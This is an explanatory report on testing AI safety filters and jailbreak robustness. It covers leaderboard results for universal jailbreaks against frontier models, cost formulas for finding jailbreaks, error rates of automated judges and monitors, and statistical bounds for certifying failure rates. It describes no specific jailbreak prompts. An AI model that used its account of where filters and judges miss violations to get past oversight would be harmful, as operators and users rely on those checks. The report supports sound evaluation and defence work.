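Anthropic's most basic classifier failure involved no attacker. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues had found during development that faults in the surrounding software could be as effective as a jailbreak, and they recommend testing the system end to end.

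## What outside testers find in guarded models

Anthropic tested filters it built around its own model. Outside testers usually can't inspect a system's components, so they send messages and judge the replies, much as an attacker would. They learn little about which guardrail stopped a request, but they can run the same attacks on several companies' models and compare the results.

### The same attacks on four models

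FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, made such a comparison in July 2026. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* covers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The researchers prepared 360 forbidden requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks.

They then built 1,500 attacks by combining known techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. A program put together 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500, favouring techniques that tend to work.

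FAR.AI counts an attack as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75 per cent of the requests in a domain, or 54 of the 72. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it if it worked on fewer than four. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 more requests, again with a 50 per cent cut-off, and ran only those that passed both rounds on the full set.

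| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

Against Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6 per cent of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46 and 2 per cent. The expert had not tailored the attacks to any model, and both sets worked best in mostly the same domains. Random search can therefore show where a model is weak but greatly understate how easily a skilled person could exploit the weakness.

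The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Automated graders judged whether each attack had worked, and people who checked 600 replies found that the graders had missed 24 per cent of the successful attacks. At that rate, an attack that worked on 90 per cent of requests would score about 69 per cent and not count as universal. The zeros look more reliable, because the 600 replies included 200 from slightly older Claude and GPT models, and people found no successful attacks among those.

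Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more serious than others. FAR.AI's graders checked whether an answer was specific, relevant and usable, but not whether the instructions were correct or how much they would help someone cause harm. The count of 231 jailbreaks therefore doesn't measure how dangerous Gemini is. But the objection doesn't explain the gap between the models, since all four received the same requests and FAR.AI graded them by the same criteria.

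FAR.AI also turned its tests into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which it suggests governments could use in procurement. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found combination of these techniques reliably gets practical help in the five domains. Some developers' defences already achieve this, so a model that fails is clearly behind its competitors. Passing shows only that a model has withstood this set of attacks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI warns that its result for the two strongest models is "not a certificate of safety".

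### What the dollar figures measure

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak. The researchers spent about $3,700 on the random search and found 63. This figure applies to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. In cybersecurity alone, the average was $24.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and ten that are variations on one idea are little better than one. *AI Security Leaderboard* therefore includes a second estimate. It imagines an attacker who takes combinations in random order, tests each on 8 requests, and extends the test to 103 requests if the combination looks promising. A sample of 103 is large enough to distinguish a success rate of 85 per cent from one of 75 per cent fairly reliably. The expected cost is

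*c* × [8 + *s*(103 − 8)] × (*N*/*W*) × *R*.

Here *c* is the average cost of one attempt, *s* is the share of combinations that pass the short test, *N* is the number of combinations in the pool, and *W* is the number expected to pass both tests. *R* raises the cost when successful combinations resemble one another.

By this estimate, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok and between $307 and $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model. Of the other four domains, cybersecurity is the cheapest for Grok by the simple average but the most expensive by the second method. The four models rank the same under both methods, so the measure is more useful for comparing models than for comparing domains or estimating the cost of an attack.

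For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, *W* is practically zero and the formula gives no finite cost. The researchers then replace *W* with about 3, a statistical convention called the rule of three. If a share *r* of all combinations worked, the probability that *N* random ones would all fail is

(1 − *r*)^*N* ≈ *e*^(−*rN*).

This probability falls to 5 per cent when *rN* is about 3. After 1,000 failures, one can therefore be 95 per cent confident that at most about 3 combinations in 1,000 work. An attacker who picked at random would then need at least 333 tries on average, which FAR.AI estimates would cost about $14,200.

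That figure is a lower limit on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. If exactly 3 in 1,000 combinations worked, about 9 per cent of attackers would find one within 33 tries, at a tenth of the average cost. The limit also depends on how many combinations the testers tried. If they had tried 10,000 without success, it would have been about ten times as high for the same model.

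The $14,200 limit is also rough. FAR.AI gives the same figure for an attacker who skips the short test, although by the formula that attacker would spend up to 13 times as much on each combination. It also gives the same figure for biology on Grok and Gemini, so the limit can't show which of these models is hardest to break.

### Attackers who learn from each failure

The researchers fixed all 1,500 attacks in advance. They left out methods that query a model repeatedly and adjust the attack based on its responses, because running them on so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. Leaving them out makes every model on the list look more robust than it would against a real attacker, who can adapt.

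Testing only for universal jailbreaks can hide differences between strong models. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.8, so the two models are level on this test. Yet Anthropic's adaptive automated attacker succeeded about ten times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Fable 5. The tasks were different, but a gap that large would matter to anyone choosing between the two.

Testers who adapt their methods have also broken OpenAI models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks. The Leaderboard tests found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did find one. The jailbreak got the model to give forbidden help on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step tasks.

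OpenAI then put much more effort into GPT-5.6, spending more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours, according to an account of the card by the security vendor Penligent. The jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks and did not appear to make the model less capable. Loss of capability had provided some protection in Anthropic's tests, where two attacks greatly reduced Claude Opus 4's score on science questions.

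OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week after the card was published, so the fixes may have contributed to the model's good result. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, cite GPT-5.6 Sol as the latest example of an advanced model with a universal jailbreak in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026).

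The institute had similar results with other models. Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work there, reported that the team had jailbroken every model it had tried to test. But the work was getting slower. One model took about 10 minutes to jailbreak, and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Davies calls time a rough measure, and these are only two models. The team also broke the first with a public attack it already knew. Still, a fortyfold increase is hard to dismiss, especially since the testers were also gaining experience.

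Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in defences such as separate classifiers. In a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, more capable models were only slightly harder to break, so buyers can't assume that a more capable model will be much better guarded. Davies also expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

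Published results also leave out some of what testers know, so a lack of published jailbreaks is weak evidence that a model is secure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the bounty programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for weapons-related jailbreaks, whose participants need the company's consent to disclose what they find. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the address given for Grok's developer and received only an automatic reply.

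### Results for models released since September 2026

Testers with special access can check one guardrail at a time. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it gave SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks, several versions of the model with different safeguards switched on. In one test, SecureBio asked the models for help with evading biological screening. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without the external classifiers rarely refused these requests, while every version with the full safeguards refused them all.

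The classifiers provided almost all the protection in this test, and the model's own training would have given little if they had failed. An ordinary outsider would have seen a perfect result and had no reason to suspect this. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it is 1.4 per cent on chemical weapons and 2.9 per cent on biological weapons. The figures are 2.3 and 3.3 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7 and 6.2 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 24 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra, or 11 on Gemini 4 Neon, for an even chance of at least one success on a biological weapons request. An attacker who repeats a failed idea would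 need more attempts, while one who learns from the failures might need fewer. A single success is also a much smaller achievement than a universal jailbreak.

In a public contest that Gray Swan held in late November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models and succeeded 2.8 per cent of the time. Nearly three quarters of the participants never succeeded, and the other 1,179 averaged about 133 successes each. A studio that asks a handful of employees to attack its game may learn very little, because most people are bad at finding successful attacks. Success rates for individual models ranged from 0.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

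Persistence can matter as much as technique in getting past a model's safeguards. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal programmes. All four chatbots refused at first, but the testers later obtained information that the office considered viable for planning attacks. Four tests are too few to give a failure rate, but they show that an initial refusal is weak evidence that a chatbot will keep refusing.

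### Protection depends on the kind of harm

A model can be hard to jailbreak on one subject and easy on another. Davies reports that his team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for requests within a narrow category of biological misuse, and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributes the difference to companies' efforts to protect a few subjects.

FAR.AI's results show a similar pattern. The researchers sent their 360 requests without any jailbreak and recorded how often the provider's system blocked one before the model wrote anything. The table gives the results as ranges because each domain had two sets of requests.

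| Subject of the request | Fable 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 81–100% | 97–100% | 81–83% |
| Chemical | 100% | 0–3% | 0–3% | 39% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 3–20% | 0% | 3–8% |
| Explosives | 100% | 6–11% | 0% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks | 100% | 81–94% | 0% | 0% |

Biology is the only domain in which all four providers blocked most requests at this stage, and the only one in which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok or Gemini. The expert's attacks produced ten biology jailbreaks for the earlier Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

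Blocking requests before the model answers is at most part of the explanation. Nearly all the chemical and explosives requests sent to GPT-5.6 Sol reached the model, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in those domains. Refusal training or checks on the reply may have stopped the attacks. The table doesn't show which, because it covers only requests blocked before the model answered.

Models also don't reliably block the most severe requests. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to write persuasive text on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, without a jailbreak, while GPT and Claude models complied with almost none on the most extreme topics. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the weakest built-in safeguards. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026)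 found that low-skill attackers got past them 98 to 100 per cent of the time, even on weapons and terrorism, and that an old public jailbreak for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. A studio that chose this model would have to rely almost entirely on its own filters.

A storefront that sells the warlord's game has little reason to worry about nerve gas recipes. It worries about sexual content, abuse of players and conversations about self-harm, and there is much less evidence on how well models resist attacks in these areas. OpenAI does publish results for them, but with its external filters switched off. On difficult conversations based on real use, the share of replies that stayed within the rules was:

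| Kind of content | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest version |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and harassment | 98% | 100% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 97% | 97% |
| Sexual content | 95% | 94% |
| Self-harm | 95% | 95% |
| Gore | 71% | 59% |

OpenAI chose these conversations because earlier models had handled them badly, so the error rates are far above those in ordinary use. The model is weakest on gore, which players are likely to ask a warlord character about. OpenAI designed the model's newest protections for other dangers. It added classifiers that monitor the activations of Sol and the mid-priced Terra in sensitive domains, and made Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. The extra limits on gore and sexual content for users who may be under 18 apply in ChatGPT, so a studio that builds its own game on the model can't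 rely on them.

OpenAI predicts that about 0.07 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies in ordinary ChatGPT conversations would break the company's rules on sexual content before any filtering. At that rate, about 14,000 of the warlord's 20 million replies a month would break them. A filter that missed 10 per cent of those would let about 1,400 through, even if no player tried to get sexual content. Deliberate attempts would add to that number.

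Public comparisons are beginning to cover more of these harms. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that includes self-harm and child safety alongside weapons and hacking. The index tests whether refusals withstand common adversarial techniques. It also counts how often a model answers harmless requests, so a model can't get a top score by refusing everything. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. It leaves for later both non-consensual sexual imagery and subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right response depends more on judgement.

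FAR.AI argues that a model with weak protection against biological weapons and cyberattacks is probably weak elsewhere too, because developers have worked hardest on those two dangers. But strong protection there doesn't show that a model is well protected elsewhere. For example, a game studio that rents a model to play a warlord character could truthfully tell a storefront that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for that model, yet a player might still get a sex scene out of the character in only ten minutes.

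## Deciding what counts as a failure in a test

All these success rates depend on a judge, the person or model that labels each test output as a violation or not. Judges make mistakes, and two judges can give the same filter very different scores. A storefront that receives a miss rate from a studio therefore needs to know who or what judged the outputs and how often that judge is wrong.

### Four kinds of judge

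People can read each output and label it. Five members of FAR.AI's testing team labelled 600 replies to check the automated graders behind *AI Security Leaderboard*. They began with ten shared examples, discussed their differences and refined the instructions. A second person labelled a fifth of the replies, and agreement was 0.80 on a measure called Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 if labellers agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. When violations and acceptable replies are about equally common, 0.80 means that two people disagree on roughly one reply in ten. People also make plain errors. Reviewers who did not know the earlier verdicts rechecked 74 violations that the graders had apparently missed, and they changed 16 of the human labels.

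At a minute per reply, a person would need about 170 hours to label 10,000 replies. It is faster to have a model score each reply against a rubric, a list of what a violating reply would contain. Anthropic graded answers in its bounty programmes this way. FAR.AI combined a rubric with separate scores for compliance and relevance, and counted an attack as successful only if the reply passed all three thresholds. One low score was therefore enough to exclude a real violation, which may help explain why the graders missed about a quarter of the successful attacks but wrongly flagged only 2.3 per cent of the failed ones.

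The simplest automated judge is a model that answers yes or no. Small models can do this badly while appearing reliable. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) describes graders with 7 to 9 billion parameters that can agree with a much larger judge on nearly four fifths of cases and still under-report successful jailbreaks by a factor of more than twenty. They misclassified compliant replies as evasive, and the overall agreement hid this because most replies in such tests are refusals. Fictional framing made the error more likely, which is a concern when testing a game. Counting how often a judge returns each label is an easy check, since a judge that never reports a violation may be missing them.

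A tester can also run a second filter on the outputs and count what it flags. This is quick, but the second filter applies its own categories. Llama Guard 3 caught almost none of the violations in Roblox's test, so using it as the judge would have made almost any filter on that platform look nearly perfect.

### Judging the output of attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares how automated judges and people classify model outputs produced under attack. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from a public test and used five attack methods on four freely downloadable models. People then rated 6,642 of the outputs that an automated judge had considered harmful. The scale ran from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance, and the researchers counted 3 and above as harmful. Four other automated judges, including Llama Guard 3, classified the same outputs.

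By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the outputs harmful, or 22 per cent. (The paper prints the percentages the other way round, but it also says that higher ratings were rarer, which agrees with the counts.) The four judges averaged 57 per cent accuracy according to the text and 53 per cent according to a caption, while random guessing would score 50. Changing the threshold would not have helped much, because a judge called JailJudge, given one harmful and one harmless output from the same model, scored the harmful one higher only 48 to 64 per cent of the time, depending on the attack.

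The researchers give three reasons why judges that did well in earlier tests did so badly here. Attacks can produce distorted text unlike the examples a judge learned from. Models also differ in style. On requests without a jailbreak, one judge was right about one model's responses 45 per cent of the time and about another's 58 per cent of the time. Some subjects are also harder to judge, so a judge may recognise explicit violence but not subtle propaganda.

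Some attacks also give the judge many chances to make a mistake. Studies usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its outputs, and one of the five methods tries each request up to 10,000 times. A judge that flagged only 1 harmless output in 1,000 would almost certainly flag at least one in 10,000 attempts, even if the model never complied. To correct for this, the researchers multiplied each success rate, calculated the usual way, by the share of flags that people had confirmed. In their main example, the method with many attempts fell from most successful to least successful. They recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first.

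The comparison with a coin toss applies only to difficult cases. Because people labelled only outputs that one judge had already flagged, the data leaves out most plain refusals, which are common and easy to classify. FAR.AI's graders, which used a newer model, agreed with people on 89 per cent of a broader sample. Labelling only flagged outputs also means that the study can't show how many violations the first judge missed, so its corrected success rates may be too low. The study is stronger evidence that false alarms inflate success rates than that automated judges are useless.

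### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If a tester knows how often a judge is wrong, a formula can correct the result. A judge's sensitivity is the share of violations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it leaves alone. The flagged share of outputs consists of real violations and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

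Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a way to correct estimates of how common a condition is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to language models that act as judges.

Suppose testers collect 10,000 of the warlord's replies that got past the filter, and a judge with 80 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity flags 2.0 per cent of them. The corrected violation rate is 0.01/0.79, or about 1.3 per cent. Of the 200 flagged replies, about 101 are violations and 99 are false alarms. The judge missed about 25 other violations.

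The result depends heavily on the specificity:

| Specificity | Corrected rate, if the judge flags 2.0% and has 80% sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2.4% |
| 99.5% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 1.3% |
| 98% | 0% |
| 97% | below zero, which is impossible |

Testers have to estimate the judge's specificity from outputs that people have labelled. If people label 200 replies as acceptable and the judge wrongly flags two of them, the estimate is 99 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 96.4 to 99.9 per cent. That range covers every row of the table.

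The problem gets worse as violations become rarer. If 1 reply in 10,000 breaks the rules, a million replies contain 100 violations. The same judge would flag 80 of those violations and about 10,000 acceptable replies, for an observed rate of 1.008 per cent. With no violations, the observed rate would be 1.000 per cent. No realistic amount of labelling would establish the judge's specificity precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

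Testers can avoid most of this difficulty by having people read every reply the judge flags. In the example with 10,000 replies, they would read 200 and could remove the false alarms without knowing the judge's specificity. Missed violations are harder to find. The 9,800 unflagged replies contain 25 of them, so a person who read 400 at random would find about one on average.

The formula is also valid only if the judge's error rates are the same in the test as in the labelled sample. That is doubtful when the system is under attack or when products are being compared. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two systems that each fail on half of all attacks. A judge is 80 per cent accurate on both, yet it reports a failure rate of 46 per cent for the first and 60 per cent for the second. These figures imply that it flags 76 per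 cent of violations and 16 per cent of acceptable replies from the first system, and 90 and 30 per cent from the second. A storefront that relied on this judge would prefer the first system, even though both fail equally often.

Correcting a result with error rates from another system can make it less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the effect of any mismatch in these rates grows as the correction formula's denominator shrinks. For a judge with 57 per cent sensitivity and 57 per cent specificity, the denominator is 0.14, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes about seven points in the corrected one. In a comparison of two models' answers to exam questions, using one model's error rates for both produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

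### Filters and judges that fail together

A judge is least useful when it misses the same violations as the filter. Suppose a model produces 1,000 violations and the filter lets 100 through, a miss rate of 10 per cent. A judge that also misses 10 per cent, independently of the filter, finds 90 of those 100, so the measured miss rate is 9 per cent. But if the judge misses 80 per cent of those 100, it finds only 20, and the measured miss rate falls to 2 per cent.

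The correction formula doesn't fix this if testers use the judge's overall sensitivity of 90 per cent, which would raise the count only from 20 cases to about 22. They need the judge's sensitivity on violations that got past this particular filter, and people can measure that only by finding such violations without using the judge.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap substantially more between models that come from the same developer or have the same base architecture. Roblox Guard 1.0 and Llama Guard 3 both come from Meta's language models, so either would be a questionable judge of the other. Choosing a judge from a different supplier helps only to a limited extent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become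 more capable, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between different kinds of judges from different vendors.

Adding more judges has the same weakness. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were sometimes nearly unanimous and still wrong. Three of them were right 51 to 59 per cent of the time overall, but only 17 to 30 per cent of the time on cases that all the other judges got wrong. Disagreement between judges is a good reason to have a person check a reply, but checking only those replies would miss the errors that judges share.

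### CorrectGuard

Sometimes a contract or privacy rule forbids people to read the replies. For these cases, three Microsoft researchers propose using a separate model to estimate whether a filter's verdicts are right (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, *CorrectGuard*, 2026). The model receives a text and the filter's yes-or-no verdict, and returns its own verdict or a probability that the filter was correct. It learns from labelled texts collected elsewhere and needs no access to the filter's workings.

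In the main version, the evaluator reads the text but no person does. A stricter version withholds the text from the evaluator too. It removes personal details, converts the text into a string of 3,072 ones and zeros that roughly represents its meaning, and randomly changes some of the digits to protect privacy.

The researchers tested CorrectGuard on three filters and 13 public datasets. They held out one dataset at a time, so the evaluator was never trained on the kind of text it had to assess. The table shows how often each filter was right and how often the evaluator correctly judged whether the filter was right.

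| Filter | Filter's own accuracy | Best evaluator that reads the text | Evaluator with the coded text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 68% | 79% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 69% | 83% | 72% |

An evaluator that assumed every verdict was right would be as accurate as the filter itself. An evaluator that reads the text does much better, but the coded version barely improves on that baseline.

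Some versions of the evaluator also rank verdicts by how trustworthy they are. With the best rankings, an operator could accept 24 to 36 per cent of a filter's verdicts with an error rate of at most 10 per cent, and send the rest to a stronger automated check. The evaluator's probabilities were off by 20 percentage points or more on average, so adding them up would not give a usable error rate. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend CorrectGuard for ranking verdicts but not for estimating a filter's overall accuracy.

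A storefront barred from reading players' conversations could use CorrectGuard if the rules still allow automated processing. The studio could run the evaluator on its own systems and send the storefront only scores and counts. These might show that verdicts had become less trustworthy after an update, but the storefront could not use them to certify a miss rate. The tests used mostly requests and attacks rather than replies, and the evaluator would need labelled examples of the warlord's own rules. If even automated reading is forbidden, the coded version is too weak, because at a 10 per cent error rate it could identify only 14 per cent of one filter's verdicts as trustworthy, and less than 2 per cent of the others'.

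### When careful people disagree

Suppose a game studio allows threats but forbids gore, and a warlord character tells a player, "Your head will hang above my gate." Two testers who have read the rule carefully could still disagree, with one passing the line as a threat and the other failing it because it describes a severed head.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of such disagreements, which call for different remedies. A labeller who misunderstood the task, for instance by rating the player's message instead of the reply, needs better training. If the rule is ambiguous, the studio should clarify it, for example by saying whether a threatened injury counts as gore. If the labellers disagree about what is acceptable for a twelve-year-old, somebody has to decide whose view applies. Taking a majority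 vote hides which of these causes was responsible.

Disagreement is common even among people who know the rules well. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 Reddit communities and found that about one in seven belonged to a case that moderators disputed. Language models did worse on these cases than on undisputed ones. The communities were mainly political and controversial, so the share may be lower elsewhere, though other text, such as a villain's dialogue, is also hard to label. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two people labelled social media posts using finished guidelines, and most of their disagreements concerned rude, intolerant or threatening content.

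The test requests can be as debatable as the replies. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests about politics that a published jailbreak study had treated as forbidden. They judged that answering only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. The study had counted answers to such requests as successful attacks.

A studio can find some ambiguities in its rules before testing begins. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a model that labels content according to a written policy, describes having an AI system label the same texts under two slightly different versions of a policy. People then read only the texts whose labels differed and clarified the policy's wording. The warlord's studio could check its rule on gore this way.

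Some replies will remain disputed, and a test report should count them separately. If 10,000 replies include 20 clear violations and 60 disputed ones, the failure rate is 0.2 per cent without the disputed replies and 0.8 per cent with them. Testers can't use the correction formula to choose between these rates, because it applies only once people have settled which replies are violations.

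## What a sample of test conversations can certify

Once people have agreed which replies are violations, a studio can count the failures in a test and estimate how often the game might fail in untested conversations. The result can serve as a certificate, which is a stated limit on a failure rate, with a confidence level and the conditions under which it holds.

### When a test finds no failures

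Suppose a tester picks 3,000 of the warlord's conversations at random and reviewers find no violations in them. The true failure rate could still be above zero. The rule of three, which FAR.AI used to estimate the cost of a jailbreak, puts the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* independent tests without a failure. For 3,000 clean conversations, the limit is about 0.1 per cent.

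A perfect score on 3,000 test conversations does not rule out a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, which would mean 2,000 failures a month across the game's 2 million conversations. To certify that at most one conversation in a million contains a sexual reply, the studio would need 3 million clean conversations, more than the game has in a month. Reading them at two minutes each would take 100,000 hours.

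*From Deferral to Learning* (2025) gives the exact upper limit on the failure rate after *n* clean tests as 1 − *δ*^(1/*n*), where *δ* is the accepted chance of error. For 99 per cent confidence, *δ* is 0.01, and the limit for 3,000 clean tests rises to 0.15 per cent, or about 3,000 failures a month. The confidence level describes the method, not any particular game. If a storefront tested 1,000 games at 95 per cent confidence and their failure rates were all just above 0.1 per cent, about 50 would pass by luck. The limit also assumes that the readers recognise every violation. If they catch only 80 per cent, the limit is a quarter higher.

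### When a test finds some failures

For tests that do turn up failures, testers can use a method that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It finds the failure rate *p* at which *k* or fewer failures in *n* tests would have a probability of exactly *δ*:

P(0) + P(1) + … + P(*k*) = *δ*, where P(*i*) = C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*).

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* tests fail. Suppose a filter misses 3 of 500 violating replies. The observed miss rate is 0.6 per cent, but a filter with a true rate of 1.54 per cent would still have a 5 per cent chance of missing three or fewer. The 95 per cent upper limit is therefore about 1.5 per cent, two and a half times the observed rate. If the filter missed the same share of a larger sample, 30 of 5,000, the limit would fall to about 0.8 per cent.

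Both formulas assume that testers draw cases at random from the conversations the certificate will cover, and that the outcomes are independent. Suppose the 3,000 clean conversations are 100 variations on each of 30 scripts. If all the variations on a script succeed or fail together, the test amounts to 30 independent cases, and the upper limit is about 10 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent.

A studio can sample ordinary conversations from its logs, but nobody has a list of future attacks to sample from. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines an artificial population of attacks, each of which a program builds by stringing together questions from a fixed collection. One version of the program picks questions independently, another follows a chain of related questions, and a third moves closer to the forbidden subject after the model answers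 and further away after it refuses.

A random sample of test conversations supports a claim about the whole population it is drawn from. Twenty attacks of five messages each contain 100 messages, which a program could recombine into 100^5, or 10 billion, different five-message sequences. A fixed test of the original attacks covers only 20 of them. Using random samples, the researchers established with 95 per cent confidence that the worst model gave dangerous answers in at least 70 per cent of the conversations in one population. Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier were the safest models, though three of the researchers work for Amazon.

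A certificate can therefore cover an adaptive attacker if the attacker follows a procedure fixed in advance. It doesn't cover a person who thinks of an attack the procedure would never produce. The 70 per cent figure also applies only to conversations designed to provoke dangerous answers, so it can't be used to estimate the failure rate among ordinary users.

### Repeated tries

A low failure rate per try gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each try has a 0.1 per cent chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is

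1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63 per cent.

The same thing happens within a conversation. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) starts from a guarantee that each turn is safe with probability at least *p*, whatever came before. Over *k* turns, the guarantee shrinks to *p*^*k*, so 99 per cent per turn becomes 90 per cent over ten turns and 61 per cent over 50. The paper derives tighter bounds from the structure of conversations, and all six models in its experiments were safer than the bounds guaranteed.

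Correlation between tries can change the 63 per cent figure in either direction. If all 1,000 tries would succeed or fail together, the chance of success stays at 0.1 per cent. If an attacker instead has a list of 1,000 wordings, exactly one of which works, and tries each of them once in random order, each try on its own has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, but the attacker is certain to succeed by the end. An attacker who learns from each failure can also do better than 63 per cent, because the chance of success rises from one try to the next.

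Forbidden requests also differ in difficulty. An average success rate of 0.1 per cent could mean that 1 request in 100 works a tenth of the time and the others never work. In that case, 1,000 tries at every request would succeed on only 1 per cent of them. If a tester reports only the average, readers cannot tell this case from one where every request works 0.1 per cent of the time and 1,000 tries at each would succeed on about 63 per cent of them.

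Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate how success rates vary between requests and use the result to forecast longer attacks. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If a share *s* of requests has succeeded at least once after *n* tries each, the forecast after *N* tries is

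1 − (1 − *s*) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*.

The researchers fit *α* to the test results. A small *α* means that many requests hardly ever succeed, so extra tries help the attacker less. For example, if 60 per cent of requests have succeeded after 100 tries and *α* is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 80 per cent.

A test of the forecasting method covered 159 harmful requests, three kinds of attack, two models and two automated judges. Forecasts for 1,000 tries based on the first 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate, was off by 12.04 points. It usually forecast too few successes because it treats a request that failed 100 times as one that can never succeed. The attacks' ranking by success rate also changed with the number of tries. Against one model, an attack that was less successful on the first try overtook another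 after 15 tries.

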